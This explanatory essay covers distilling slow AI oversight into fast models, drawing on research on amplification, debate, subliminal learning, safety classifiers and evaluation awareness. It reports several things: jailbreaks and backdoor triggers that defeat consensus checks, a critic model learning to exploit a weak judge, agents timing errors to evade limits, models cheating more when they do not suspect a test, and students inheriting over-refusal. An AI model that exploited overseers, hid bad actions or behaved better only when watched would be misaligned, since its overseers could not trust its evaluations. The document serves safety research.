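Averages are especially unreliable against adversaries. If one prompt in 10,000 has a divergence of 1,000 nats and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1, and an attacker needs only that one prompt. The bounds of Emde and colleagues and of Kalai and colleagues hold for each prompt separately. To defeat consensus sampling with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s of the models. But Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, work on many models at once. If such a prompt also works on the teacher, even a perfect copy of the teacher would be unsafe.

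## Can slow oversight be distilled repeatedly without losing safety?

A distilled overseer is fast enough that a person can consult many copies of it, and the person and copies together may judge better than either could alone. Developers could distil the team's judgments into a new student, give the person copies of that student, and repeat. Paul Christiano proposed this scheme, iterated distillation and amplification, to train AI systems that are more capable than people but still do what people want. A system that only imitates a person is unlikely to become much more capable than that person, while one that learns from a reward for results may become more capable but may also earn the reward in ways nobody intended.

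The scheme works as follows:

1. A student learns to make decisions as a person would.
2. The person divides a harder task among many copies of the student and combines their answers (amplification).
3. A new student learns to reproduce the decisions of the whole team (distillation).
4. The person works with copies of the new student, and the process repeats from step 2.

For example, a person acting as someone's assistant could have one copy schedule meetings, another order lunch and another balance the budget. The scheme never defines a good decision because, according to Christiano's *Capability Amplification*, a precise statement of what people want would be extremely complicated. Christiano instead looks for a procedure that turns any policy into a better one, usually by using more computation.

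Suppose the person always works with two copies of the latest student, and the first student does nothing. After n rounds, the student imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. If the imitation of each person independently went wrong once in 1,000 decisions, and any one mistake spoiled the result, the student would fail about 64% of the time.

The safety argument is an induction, like the proof of recursive feasibility. If an overseer is safe and distillation preserves this, the student is safe. The next overseer is a person working with such students, and it is safe if working together preserves safety too. Both steps have to work in every round, because a student with a harmful tendency would make up most of the team that trains its successor. The scheme also assumes that some people could solve almost any problem by dividing it among enough assistants, which nobody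 has shown.

### The comparison with Go

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, has a similar structure. A neural network suggests moves, and a search uses the network to look ahead and find better ones. The network then learns to predict the moves the search chose, and the next search uses the improved network.

Distillation can be imperfect in this program because the next search more than makes up for the quality that the network always loses. If the network overrates a bad position, the search may steer towards it at first, but searching further ahead shows that it leads to a loss, and training corrects the rating. By analogy, an overseer's student could make some errors as long as the next amplification corrected them.

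But Go has exact rules and a single measure of success, winning, so a program that got worse would lose more games. An AI assistant could become more capable and less safe at the same time, and capability tests would show only the improvement. If a person and all the students misjudge the same kind of request, the procedure may never produce any evidence that they are wrong.

### An error budget over many rounds

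Suppose each amplification multiplies the error rate by r and each distillation adds d. The error rate then grows each round in the same way that the tube around a planned path grows each step. If r is below 1, the error rate levels off at d/(1 − r). Otherwise, it keeps rising towards 100%.

Delegation alone makes r greater than 1. If a decision depends on ten copies that each fail 1% of the time, the decision fails almost 10% of the time. Christiano therefore adds a separate step, reliability amplification, which uses several copies to make failures rarer.

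The simplest version is a majority vote among three copies. If there are two possible answers and each copy is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

e³ + 3e²(1 − e) = 3e² − 2e³.

If three copies each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 0.7%. Suppose that distilling the majority's answers into one fast student then adds 2 percentage points. The table compares this case with one in which all three copies always make the same errors.

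| Round | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 7% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 25% |

Voting removes almost all the error from earlier rounds when errors are independent, leaving mostly the error from the latest distillation, but it does not remove errors that the voters share.

Even with independent voting, the error rate would rise past 50% from any starting point if each distillation added more than about 9.6 percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann studied a similar problem in computers built from unreliable parts. He proved in 1952 that circuits of three-input majority gates can compute reliably if the gates malfunction independently and rarely enough, as Yang (2024) recounts in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*. The method fails once each gate's probability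 of malfunctioning reaches 1/6 (Evans and Schulman, 2003). This limit is higher than 9.6% because a malfunctioning gate sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

The limit is much stricter when the copies also divide up the work. Suppose a decision depends on ten subquestions, and three copies vote on each. The team's error rate is then about 10 × 3e² = 30e², and the equation e = d + 30e² has a solution only if d is at most 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points. If three teams of ten instead voted only on the final decision, the limit would be 1/1,200 with the same number of copies. The 2 points in the table would exceed both limits.

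Real questions also often have more than two answers. If a policy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, three copies will usually propose three different answers, and counting votes can't identify a bad one. Christiano's version therefore has the copies discuss their proposals and vote for every proposal they approve of. This helps only if sound copies can recognise good proposals at least slightly better than chance, and if a faulty copy is not so much cleverer than the others that it can mislead them. On long tasks, the copies also have to agree on the plan behind each action so that the others can continue when one fails.

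### Copies that fail together

Three copies of one student have the same weights, so if each gives its most likely answer, they all vote the same way. Sampling answers instead adds some variety, but how much this helps depends on how the errors are spread across requests. An error rate of 5% might mean that every request has a 5% chance of failure, which majority voting reduces to 0.7%. It might also mean that the student always fails on the same 5% of requests, which voting doesn't change. On a request where each copy fails 60% of the time, voting raises the failure rate to 65%.

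Different models' errors may not be very independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models from different developers. Voting may therefore become less effective if students become more accurate each round.

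*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts. It compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. However, some of this correlation doesn't indicate a shared fault, because if three perfect forecasters all give an event a 30% chance and it happens, they all have the same error.

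Students of one overseer have even more in common, because they learn from the same verdicts. Suppose all three copies share 60% of each copy's errors, and the rest are independent. If each distillation added 2 percentage points of error, the error rate would settle at about 5%. If the copies shared 90% of their errors, it would settle at about 22%.

### When a few mistakes are affordable

Whether an error rate of 2% is acceptable depends on how much harm one mistake can do. Christiano's *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then train the system on the decisions it actually faces. If its circumstances change, it may perform badly for a while, but further training corrects it before the losses become large.

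The formal goal uses three quantities. T is the number of decisions, and k is how many decisions pass before the system can learn from new data. ρ is the most that one decision can change the final outcome if every later decision is the right one, much like the recovery term u in the guarantee for DAgger. The system's total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, should be at most proportional to

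ρk√T.

Suppose the constant of proportionality is 1, ρ is 1 and k is 10. After 10,000 decisions, the loss is at most 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million, it is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per decision.

A standard training method provably achieves this kind of bound when the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, but Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and considers the experiments so far broadly consistent with this. The argument also requires an overseer who can judge each decision correctly. Without one, Christiano warns, even a low-stakes world could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

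In a high-stakes situation, such as the vehicle near the wall, one action can cause a catastrophe, and retraining afterwards comes too late. Westover's notes *Low vs High Stakes Alignment* describe Christiano's version of this problem, in which developers have a slow but trusted detector of catastrophic actions. The system can fail in artificial tests but must never fail in real use. With unlimited computing power, developers could run the system in every possible situation beforehand and train it on every failure.

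In practice, developers would have to train an adversary to search for failures, but some situations that trigger failures are easy to recognise and almost impossible to create in advance. For instance, a system might turn harmful only once a public blockchain reaches a certain length. Christiano therefore suggests that the adversary should only have to describe such a situation, not produce an example of it.

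### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe where its developers plan to use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent's overseer uses debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides between them.

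Debate training can also be seen as making a fast copy of slow oversight. The ideal overseer would consider every argument and counterargument, with a human judgment at the end of each line of reasoning, but this is impractical. Debaters instead follow a single line, and training should teach them to choose one that leads to the answer the full process would have given.

The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four claims:

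- Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
- Debaters who play this well are wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
- The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Hertneck and colleagues designed their reactor's teacher to tolerate a student's errors. Here the setting has to limit the effects of those errors, so the data centre is offline and the developers keep resetting it.

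Buhl and colleagues note that the limit on the agent's total loss would be proportional to ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term comes from errors that remain even when the debaters play well. If ε′ is 2% in the earlier example, this term reaches 20,000 after a million decisions, twice the first term. The average loss per decision could then stay at 0.02 or more no matter how long training continued.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage its research. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions per run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in nine million will have enough of them. But an agent that could choose when to err might take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average error rate. UK AISI's research agenda identifies this kind of strategic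 failure as the worst case for guarantees that limit only the error rate. The developers would need to limit bad actions in each run, or have a way to catch coordinated errors.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They do not know how to prove that the debaters aren't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reinforce. A debater might also win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time, and human judges may make systematic mistakes. In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims both fail. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment safety cases tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas established safety engineering uses safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

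The safety case relies on a form of debate in which a "prover" breaks a claim into smaller ones and an "estimator" assigns each a probability of being true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long texts this way. The estimator's probabilities did not improve reliably, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the method, and far more capable models might learn it. But the first claim still needs its own evidence, because training may not produce honest play even when the game rewards it.

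### Trying to prove that a copy is safe

A proof that distillation preserves safety would support the induction directly. Westover and Nathan Sheffield tried to formulate one for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. The teacher is a large circuit that takes a lot of computation to run, and the student is a smaller one. They asked whether the student could output a short proof of the teacher's answer to any input. A verifier could then check each answer without running the teacher.

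Researchers already know how to produce such proofs for some computations, but the prover must do at least as much work as the original computation. Westover also wanted the prover to use little compute, and showed that this is very unlikely to be possible in general. If every correct answer had a short proof, a computer that could guess the proof could evaluate any large circuit in far less time than its size suggests, which complexity theorists believe is impossible. The pair also considered requiring only that catastrophic answers be very rare, but found no workable version.

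They then dropped the requirement to prove every answer and let the overseer flag suspicious inputs instead. Before the student is used, the overseer can inspect it and ask the teacher about a limited number of inputs. The overseer must flag any dangerous input on which the student is wrong, but must flag no more than a few inputs if the student is a perfect copy. If an adversary can choose one input out of 2¹⁰⁰ on which the student differs from the teacher, random tests will practically never find it.

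Westover's *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* proves a result for the case where the dangerous input is random. The overseer first asks the teacher about a random sample of inputs. Many policies may fit all the answers, but with a large enough sample, nearly all of them agree with the teacher on nearly every other input. The overseer then flags a new input unless most of these policies would give the same answer as the student.

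There are far too many policies for the overseer to count, so a powerful AI counts them. The AI must prove its count in a way the overseer can check quickly, so the overseer doesn't have to trust it. If the AI breaks the rules of the proof, the overseer flags the input.

The theorem requires the teacher's behaviour to have a reasonably short description, which may not be true of human judgment. Westover also lists obstacles to using the method. The AI has to perform extremely hard computations and supply a proof for every input while the student is in use. The theorem covers only one dangerous input, although Westover thinks extending it to several may be easy. It also assumes that this input is random, which is probably the hardest condition to accept, because a malicious AI that built the student would choose the input.

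### A perfect copy of a flawed overseer

Proving that a student matches its overseer perfectly would guarantee only that the student is as good as the overseer. Suppose an overseer wrongly approves 1% of dangerous requests, and distillation raises this to 1.1%. Perfect distillation would remove less than a tenth of the student's errors, and removing the rest would require a better overseer.

A perfect copy also keeps the overseer's vulnerabilities. People respond badly to some tricks, threats and misleading arguments, and a student that imitates them well will do the same. An attacker may get only one chance to deceive a committee, but could try millions of messages on the committee's fast copy.

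Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for making such attacks harder. One idea is to divide each message among many copies of the overseer, so that none sees the whole. If a certain phrase makes the overseer fail, each copy might see only one word of it and pass on an abstract description of that word's meaning. An attacker would then have to make the copies reconstruct the phrase. Christiano originally hoped this would be enough, but later concluded that it could not work on its own.

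A model can learn to exploit an overseer's weaknesses during training, even without an outside attacker. The 2026 research update *RL on Debate Games* describes an experiment in which one model proposed solutions to mathematics problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate during training, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, and in one version it agreed with the solution until the final turn, then attacked it. These results come from a single set of training runs. A stronger judge made the same mistake, though more slowly and less often. A student that faithfully copied either judge would inherit this weakness.

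Imperfect copying may sometimes be an advantage. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025) considers training a new model on the outputs of a capable but possibly misaligned one, in the hope of transferring its skills without its misalignment. It rates such techniques as mildly to moderately promising, but finds their effectiveness hard to predict. A tight limit on how far the student can differ from the teacher would defeat their purpose, because the student would have to copy the teacher's faults too.

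## What do AI models keep and lose when they are distilled?

Distillation can pass on a teacher's skills without its faults, as Redwood Research hoped, or without its caution, which is the worry for the designer of a fast overseer. Experiments with language models have produced examples of both. Most report how often a student refused or failed on a set of test prompts. They don't compare its answers with the teacher's one by one, so they don't measure the quantity that an error budget limits.

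### Learning a safety policy by heart

A language model can follow a long safety policy if developers put the policy in its prompt, but then it has to read the policy in every conversation. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train the policy into the model instead. The method is for models that write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
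2. The model responds to safety-related prompts with the relevant part of the policy in its prompt, so its reasoning refers to the policy. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the responses, and OpenAI filters out the poor ones.
3. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it.
4. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, with the second model supplying rewards.

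In steps 2 and 3, the teacher and the student are the same model, but only the teacher can read the policy. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand.

Deliberative alignment puts the rulebook into the student's weights, so its prompt can be shorter. This is the only way the student saves time, because it still reasons before it answers. OpenAI considers that reasoning time important, since it blames some failures of earlier models on having to "respond instantly".

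OpenAI found that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing harmful requests, and also refused fewer harmless ones. In one example, a user asked in a letter-substitution cipher how to avoid the police, and o1 decoded the request, detected the trick and refused. One benchmark measures behaviour under attack by testing each model against the 10% of jailbreaks that work best on each request, but those jailbreaks come from a fixed list. o1 also differs from the other models in much more than its safety training. To set an error budget, designers would need to measure how often the trained model's verdict differs from the one it would give with the policy in its prompt.

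Other developers have tried to shorten the deliberation or leave it out. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) summarises several methods. Training on short, standard refusals restores a reasoning model's refusals but, the paper warns, can considerably reduce its reasoning ability. SafeChain distils long safety reasoning from a stronger model, while SAFEPATH trains only a short safety-minded opening. ThinkSafe has the model write its own training data. Developers add an instruction to refuse, a guard model filters the responses, and the original model trains on what remains.

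*ThinkSafe* (2026) also tests training on safety data from another family of models. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became 25.3% safer after training on data from Qwen3-8B, but reasoning got noticeably worse in every pairing of models from different families. The decline is consistent with the argument for on-policy distillation that a student learns more smoothly from text like its own.

*ThinkSafe* used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to compare a direct instruction to refuse with instructions to first analyze the risk or the user's intent. Students trained on the longer analyses gave more harmful responses than those trained with the direct instruction. A larger model might make better use of the analyses, but developers can't assume that a student becomes safer by imitating more of a slow overseer's reasoning.

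### What a student's refusals depend on

DeepSeek-R1 is a large reasoning model whose written solutions its developer used to train a series of smaller models. The main purpose was to pass on reasoning ability, so these students are a useful test of what happens to safety when it isn't the goal. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models:

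| Measure | Distilled | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic responses, benign prompts | 20.28% | 17.72% |
| Toxic responses, non-toxic prompts | 13.77% | 13.46% |
| Stereotyped responses, benign prompts | 10.50% | 4.91% |
| Stereotyped responses, untargeted prompts | 8.75% | 1.82% |
| Correct moral judgments, benign prompts | 52.49% | 59.14% |

Compared with the instruction-tuned models, the distilled models showed hardly any change in toxicity but gave stereotyped responses two to five times as often. They protected privacy better, but too often refused to answer benign moral questions. They declined only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, though declining would usually have been the right response. A single average over these measures would have hidden most of the changes. The instruction-tuned models were not the distilled models' teachers, so the figures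 compare the safety of two kinds of model and don't measure how faithfully a student copied its teacher.

Two models can refuse equally often for reasons that are not equally robust. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines where in the chain of thought a model decides to refuse. Holding the reasoning fixed made the outcome vary much less, which shows that the reasoning influences the decision. In an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the decision depended on the opening sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it developed gradually.

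The study suggests that a student trained to imitate reasoning may learn the form of deliberation "without its full function". Distillation is only one possible cause, because the two models also differ in size, developer and training. If the explanation is right, it matters most under attack, because an attacker would only have to influence the first sentence. A test of average refusal rates would not reveal this weakness.

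*SafeSteer* (2026) reports that students improved on their teacher, a model steered so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. After on-policy distillation, it found that the students in all four model families did not refuse harmless instructions excessively, and concluded that they had acquired the teacher's safety without its over-refusal.

These students would fail an error budget because they disagree with their teacher on almost every harmless request. The developers wanted this disagreement, since they used the teacher as a source of refusals and never trusted its judgment on ordinary requests. An error budget makes sense only for the kinds of requests on which the designers trust the teacher.

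*Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) offers a simple theory of which teachers make students safer. In this theory, models can only answer or refuse, and requests are either ordinary or hazardous. Distillation pushes the student towards the teacher's usual response to each kind of request. If the push is the same for both kinds, the student becomes either more useful and less safe, or safer and less useful. The student can become both safer and more useful only if the teacher pushes it towards answering ordinary requests more strongly than towards answering hazardous ones. Two teachers with the same score in mathematics can therefore produce students that differ greatly in safety.

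By this measure, *SafeSteer*'s teacher should have been poor, since it refuses almost everything. Its students may have avoided the problem because the distillation was localised. The simple theory cannot represent training that affects only part of a model's behaviour.

### Traits that the training data do not show

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from teacher to student through data that contain no visible trace of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Developers often inspect training data for harmful content before they train a student, but they may miss traits passed on this way. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on these numbers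 sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and works cat puns into its answers.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also observed it in Qwen2.5-7B. It largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models, which a short calculation may help explain.

Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's special training has changed its weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the rates at which the outputs change with the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The product of this movement with Δ is

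Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A small enough distillation step never moves the student's weights further from the teacher's, whatever the input. Training on number sequences can therefore also bring the student's opinion of cats closer to the teacher's. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, because the teacher's training update no longer describes the difference between the two models. The calculation also assumes small steps and access to the teacher's full outputs. The language models learned from sampled text over many steps, so the calculation shows how the effect could arise but doesn't prove that it must.

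*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* disputes how general subliminal learning is. It attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. This explanation is harder to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works.

*Imprinting* (2026) uses ordinary science and mathematics questions instead of number sequences, which are unusual training data. It compares three versions of one teacher: the original, one trained to accept harmful requests and one trained to avoid harm. All three answered questions from a pool of 16,364, reasoning step by step. The researchers kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly, and used one correct response from each version. The three students therefore trained on the same questions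 and only correct answers, with no harmful requests or refusals.

The paper concludes that this kind of distillation can shift a student's behaviour. The three data sets differed only in how the teachers wrote and reasoned, so any difference between the students must come from that. Developers who check only whether a teacher's answers are correct would find nothing wrong with any of the data sets.

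Adding data may strengthen the effect. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) again uses number sequences, then asks the students 300 questions on other subjects, limiting each answer to ten words. Three language models and five people judged whether the answers were unsafe, and the people did not know which model wrote each answer. This is a careful way to detect a large change, but 300 questions are too few to check a strict budget. Even if a student gave no unsafe answers, we could say with 99% confidence only that its rate was below about 1.5%.

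These studies also expose a weakness in any divergence budget that designers check only on the training data. A student might diverge very little from its teacher on number sequences, while the trait that matters appears only in conversations.

### Leaving an unwanted ability behind

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. Training the model to suppress the ability (unlearning) often leaves much of it in the weights, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests whether the remaining ability carries over to a fresh student distilled from that model.

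The researchers suppressed Korean in a model that knew both Korean and English. In a second experiment, they suppressed some arithmetic operations and kept others. They used three suppression methods in each experiment. Students with random initial weights then learned to reproduce the suppressed teachers' outputs, including those on Korean text and the unwanted arithmetic. Finally, the researchers further trained the suppressed teachers, the students, and models that had never seen the unwanted data, and compared how quickly each gained the missing abilities.

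The students resisted relearning better than their teachers. This is the reverse of subliminal learning, and the starting weights probably account for much of the difference. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher's base model already has that model's abilities, while one that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs, which show little of a suppressed ability.

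The drawback is that each student needed as many training steps as its model's original pretraining. The test measures behaviour under attack, since an attacker with access to the weights would try to restore a removed ability, but it doesn't bound what an attacker could recover with more data or a better method.

A designer who trusts the teacher and wants a faithful copy has a reason to start the student from the teacher's base model, but a different base model looks safer if the teacher may have hidden faults.

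### Screening conversations cheaply

Safety classifiers are the closest thing in use to a distilled overseer. They read conversations with a language model and block harmful ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains classifiers to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic conversations that it generates from a written set of rules called a constitution.

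Running a good classifier on every conversation is expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four systems:

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
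| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a separate classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The second system reads each answer together with the request. This helps because an answer may look harmless by itself, for example if it refers to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The third system runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier that uses three times as much compute. In total, it uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

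The fourth system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes when generating text. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe is a distilled student in the strict sense, because it was trained to reproduce the graded scores that a much larger classifier, built from Claude Sonnet 4, gave to whole exchanges. Training it on harmful-or-harmless labels instead worked about as well.

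Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small separate classifier and almost as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe and classifier shared fewer mistakes. This disagreement made the whole system safer, but a tight error budget would have discouraged it.

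The two-stage design also makes one kind of error much cheaper than the other. If the probe flags a harmless exchange, the only cost is a second check. If it misses a harmful one, the second stage never reads it. When the probe misses a fraction m₁ of harmful exchanges and the second stage misses a fraction m₂ of those it receives, the system misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂.

If each stage misses 1%, the system misses about 2%. A perfect second stage would only halve that, because the probe's misses never reach it. The designers can therefore lower the probe's threshold so that it misses fewer dangerous exchanges, much as a control engineer tightens a constraint to leave a safety margin. In a trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

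These are some of the best measurements available for an overseer that uses little compute, but they don't show how often it misses harm. The refusal rate counts only the exchanges that the system flagged, so it doesn't measure how many harmful ones got through. The attack results depend on how hard people tried. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, trying to find a single method that worked on most of eight forbidden questions. They found one after 30 hours, but none that worked on all eight.

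A rate estimated from one discovery is imprecise. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, a split of 13 to 1, or one even more favourable to the last system, would still occur about 15% of the time. The attack queries were also not a random sample, and the prizes and questions changed between some of the tests.

Expert attackers outside the prize programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the third system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. An attacker can reuse a working method, so the final system's rate of one vulnerability per 198,000 queries measures the effort needed to find a weakness, not how likely a harmful request is to succeed.

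### When the student recognises the test

Hoeffding's inequality accounts for an unlucky sample, but it can't correct for a student that behaves differently in tests than in use. A language model's input often contains clues that the model is being tested, such as an artificial company name or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some of the properties are weakening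 faster than AISI had expected.

The 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the model can tell tests from real use. A model that had the same suspicion in 96% of real conversations would have no such ability. What matters for validation is how well it can separate the two. If tests and real cases are equally common, the highest accuracy that any method of telling them apart can reach is

½(1 + TV),

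where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of case. If a model can tell them apart with 90% accuracy, TV is at least 0.8. The failure rate in use could then be up to 80 percentage points higher than in the test, however many test cases the developers ran.

The evidence is mixed on whether models use this ability. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the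 evaluation's purpose.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, was given a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. Safety researchers worry about models behaving better when they are told they are being tested, and the effect on Fable 5.2 was large. However, peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it concerns one artificial environment.

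Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports a similar pattern in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). In the experiments described there, removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. Hobbhahn also reports that some of the alignment training in joint work with OpenAI at least doubled how often the o3 model showed this awareness. A student that learns from such a model's reasoning might acquire the same habit.

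*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Nobody can correct the test results without that estimate.

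Suppose a student suspects a test in 96% of test runs but never in real use, and never fails when it suspects one. Only the other 4% of test runs then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. To show with 99% confidence that it fails in less than 1% of real runs, the developers would need about 11,500 test runs without a failure instead of 459. If it suspected every test, no number of test runs would be enough.

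More realistic tests would help. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI uses real, de-identified conversations with an earlier model to simulate how a new model would behave in use. Developers could test a distilled overseer similarly by replaying past requests and asking the slow overseer to judge a random sample of them. These requests would contain few signs of a test. But they would come from a system supervised by a different overseer, so they would include few of the situations that follow the distilled overseer's own mistakes.
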